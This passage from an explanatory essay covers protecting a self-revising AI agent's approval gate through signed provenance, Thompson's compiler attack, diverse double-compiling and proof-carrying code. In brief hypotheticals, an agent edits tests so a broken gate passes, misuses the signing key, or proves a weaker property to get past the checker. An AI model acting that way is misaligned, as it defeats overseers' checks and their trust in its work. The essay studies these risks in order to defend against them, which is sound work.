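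The tests and the build system need the same protection, because an agent that can edit a test can make a broken gate pass.

### Provenance and "Trusting Trust"

Signed provenance is a record of where software came from that others can check for tampering. Koch describes three established tools for it. SLSA records which system built a program, from which source and with which settings. In-toto records the steps in producing it, and Sigstore provides signatures and a public log. For the accounts agent, such a record could show that the running harness came from the version a person approved. It would not show that the approved version was correct, and it is worthless if the agent can use the signing key.

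The record also depends on a trustworthy build system. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described one that secretly adds a way in for intruders when it compiles the login program, and passes this behaviour on when it compiles a new version of itself. The source code of both programs is clean, so reading it would not reveal the problem.

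A coding agent that prepares releases can affect the finished package as well as the source, and an AI reviewer with a hidden weakness may approve the same flaw in every version. If an agent uses its current harness to write the next one, a fault in the current harness can carry over. For example, a faulty editing tool might silently drop part of each change.

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling as a defence against Thompson's attack. An engineer builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. The method requires builds that give identical results each time and a second compiler without the same hidden behaviour. A firm can apply the same idea to its harness by rebuilding each release on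 a separate machine and comparing the packages. It can't check the model this way, because two models asked to write the same gate will usually produce different code, so a difference wouldn't be evidence of hidden behaviour.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s to let a computer run programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety rule, the author supplies the program together with a proof that it follows the rule, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author or the tools that found the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

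Applied to an agent that revises its own gate, the method would work like this:

1. The firm writes down P and keeps the statement and the checker outside the agent's reach.
2. The agent proposes a new gate with a proof that it refuses every unregistered account.
3. The checker examines the proof against the exact code submitted.
4. If the proof is valid, the new gate replaces the old one. Otherwise the old gate stays.

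Each version comes with its own proof, so nobody has to reapprove the code by hand after each edit. The requirement is also much weaker than the Gödel machine's, because the agent must prove only that an edit preserves P, not that it is an improvement. Such a proof may take a few lines of reasoning.

The method relies on the checker, on a correct mathematical description of the programming language, and on the statement of P. The firm also has to protect the register and the route to the bank, as before. An edit could satisfy P and yet make the agent slower, more expensive or more likely to pay the wrong bill, so the firm would still need benchmark tests alongside the proof.

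### Whether cheap review and proof raise assurance

Some computer scientists expect models to make software more trustworthy overall. Martin Kleppmann of the University of Cambridge argued in a December 2025 essay, *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, that the main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labour of writing the proofs. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took some 20 person-years. A model can attempt such proofs with little human labour, and a checker rejects the invalid ones. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the main difficulty.

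Some agent research supports him. A language model wrote the proofs for Tether, and the fresh verifier in Sion and April's study caught more faults, using about 126,000 tokens per program. The verifier also raised questions about ambiguous requirements, which helps with the specification itself. If the accounts firm's reviewers were too busy to examine an edit at all, a model's review would be an improvement.

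Easier checking can also encourage people to produce more and check less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review replaced part of the human review, and developers wrote comments less often. The rate at which changes were reversed stayed flat, so this may have been a sensible use of people's time, but the data can't show whether unnoticed faults accumulated.

The gain is clearest where a small checker makes the decision. A model could produce a new proof of P for every revision of the accounts gate, so nobody would have to read the revision to know that it still blocked unregistered accounts. Somebody would still have to read the statement of P and prevent the agent from editing it, since the agent could otherwise pass the checker by proving something weaker.
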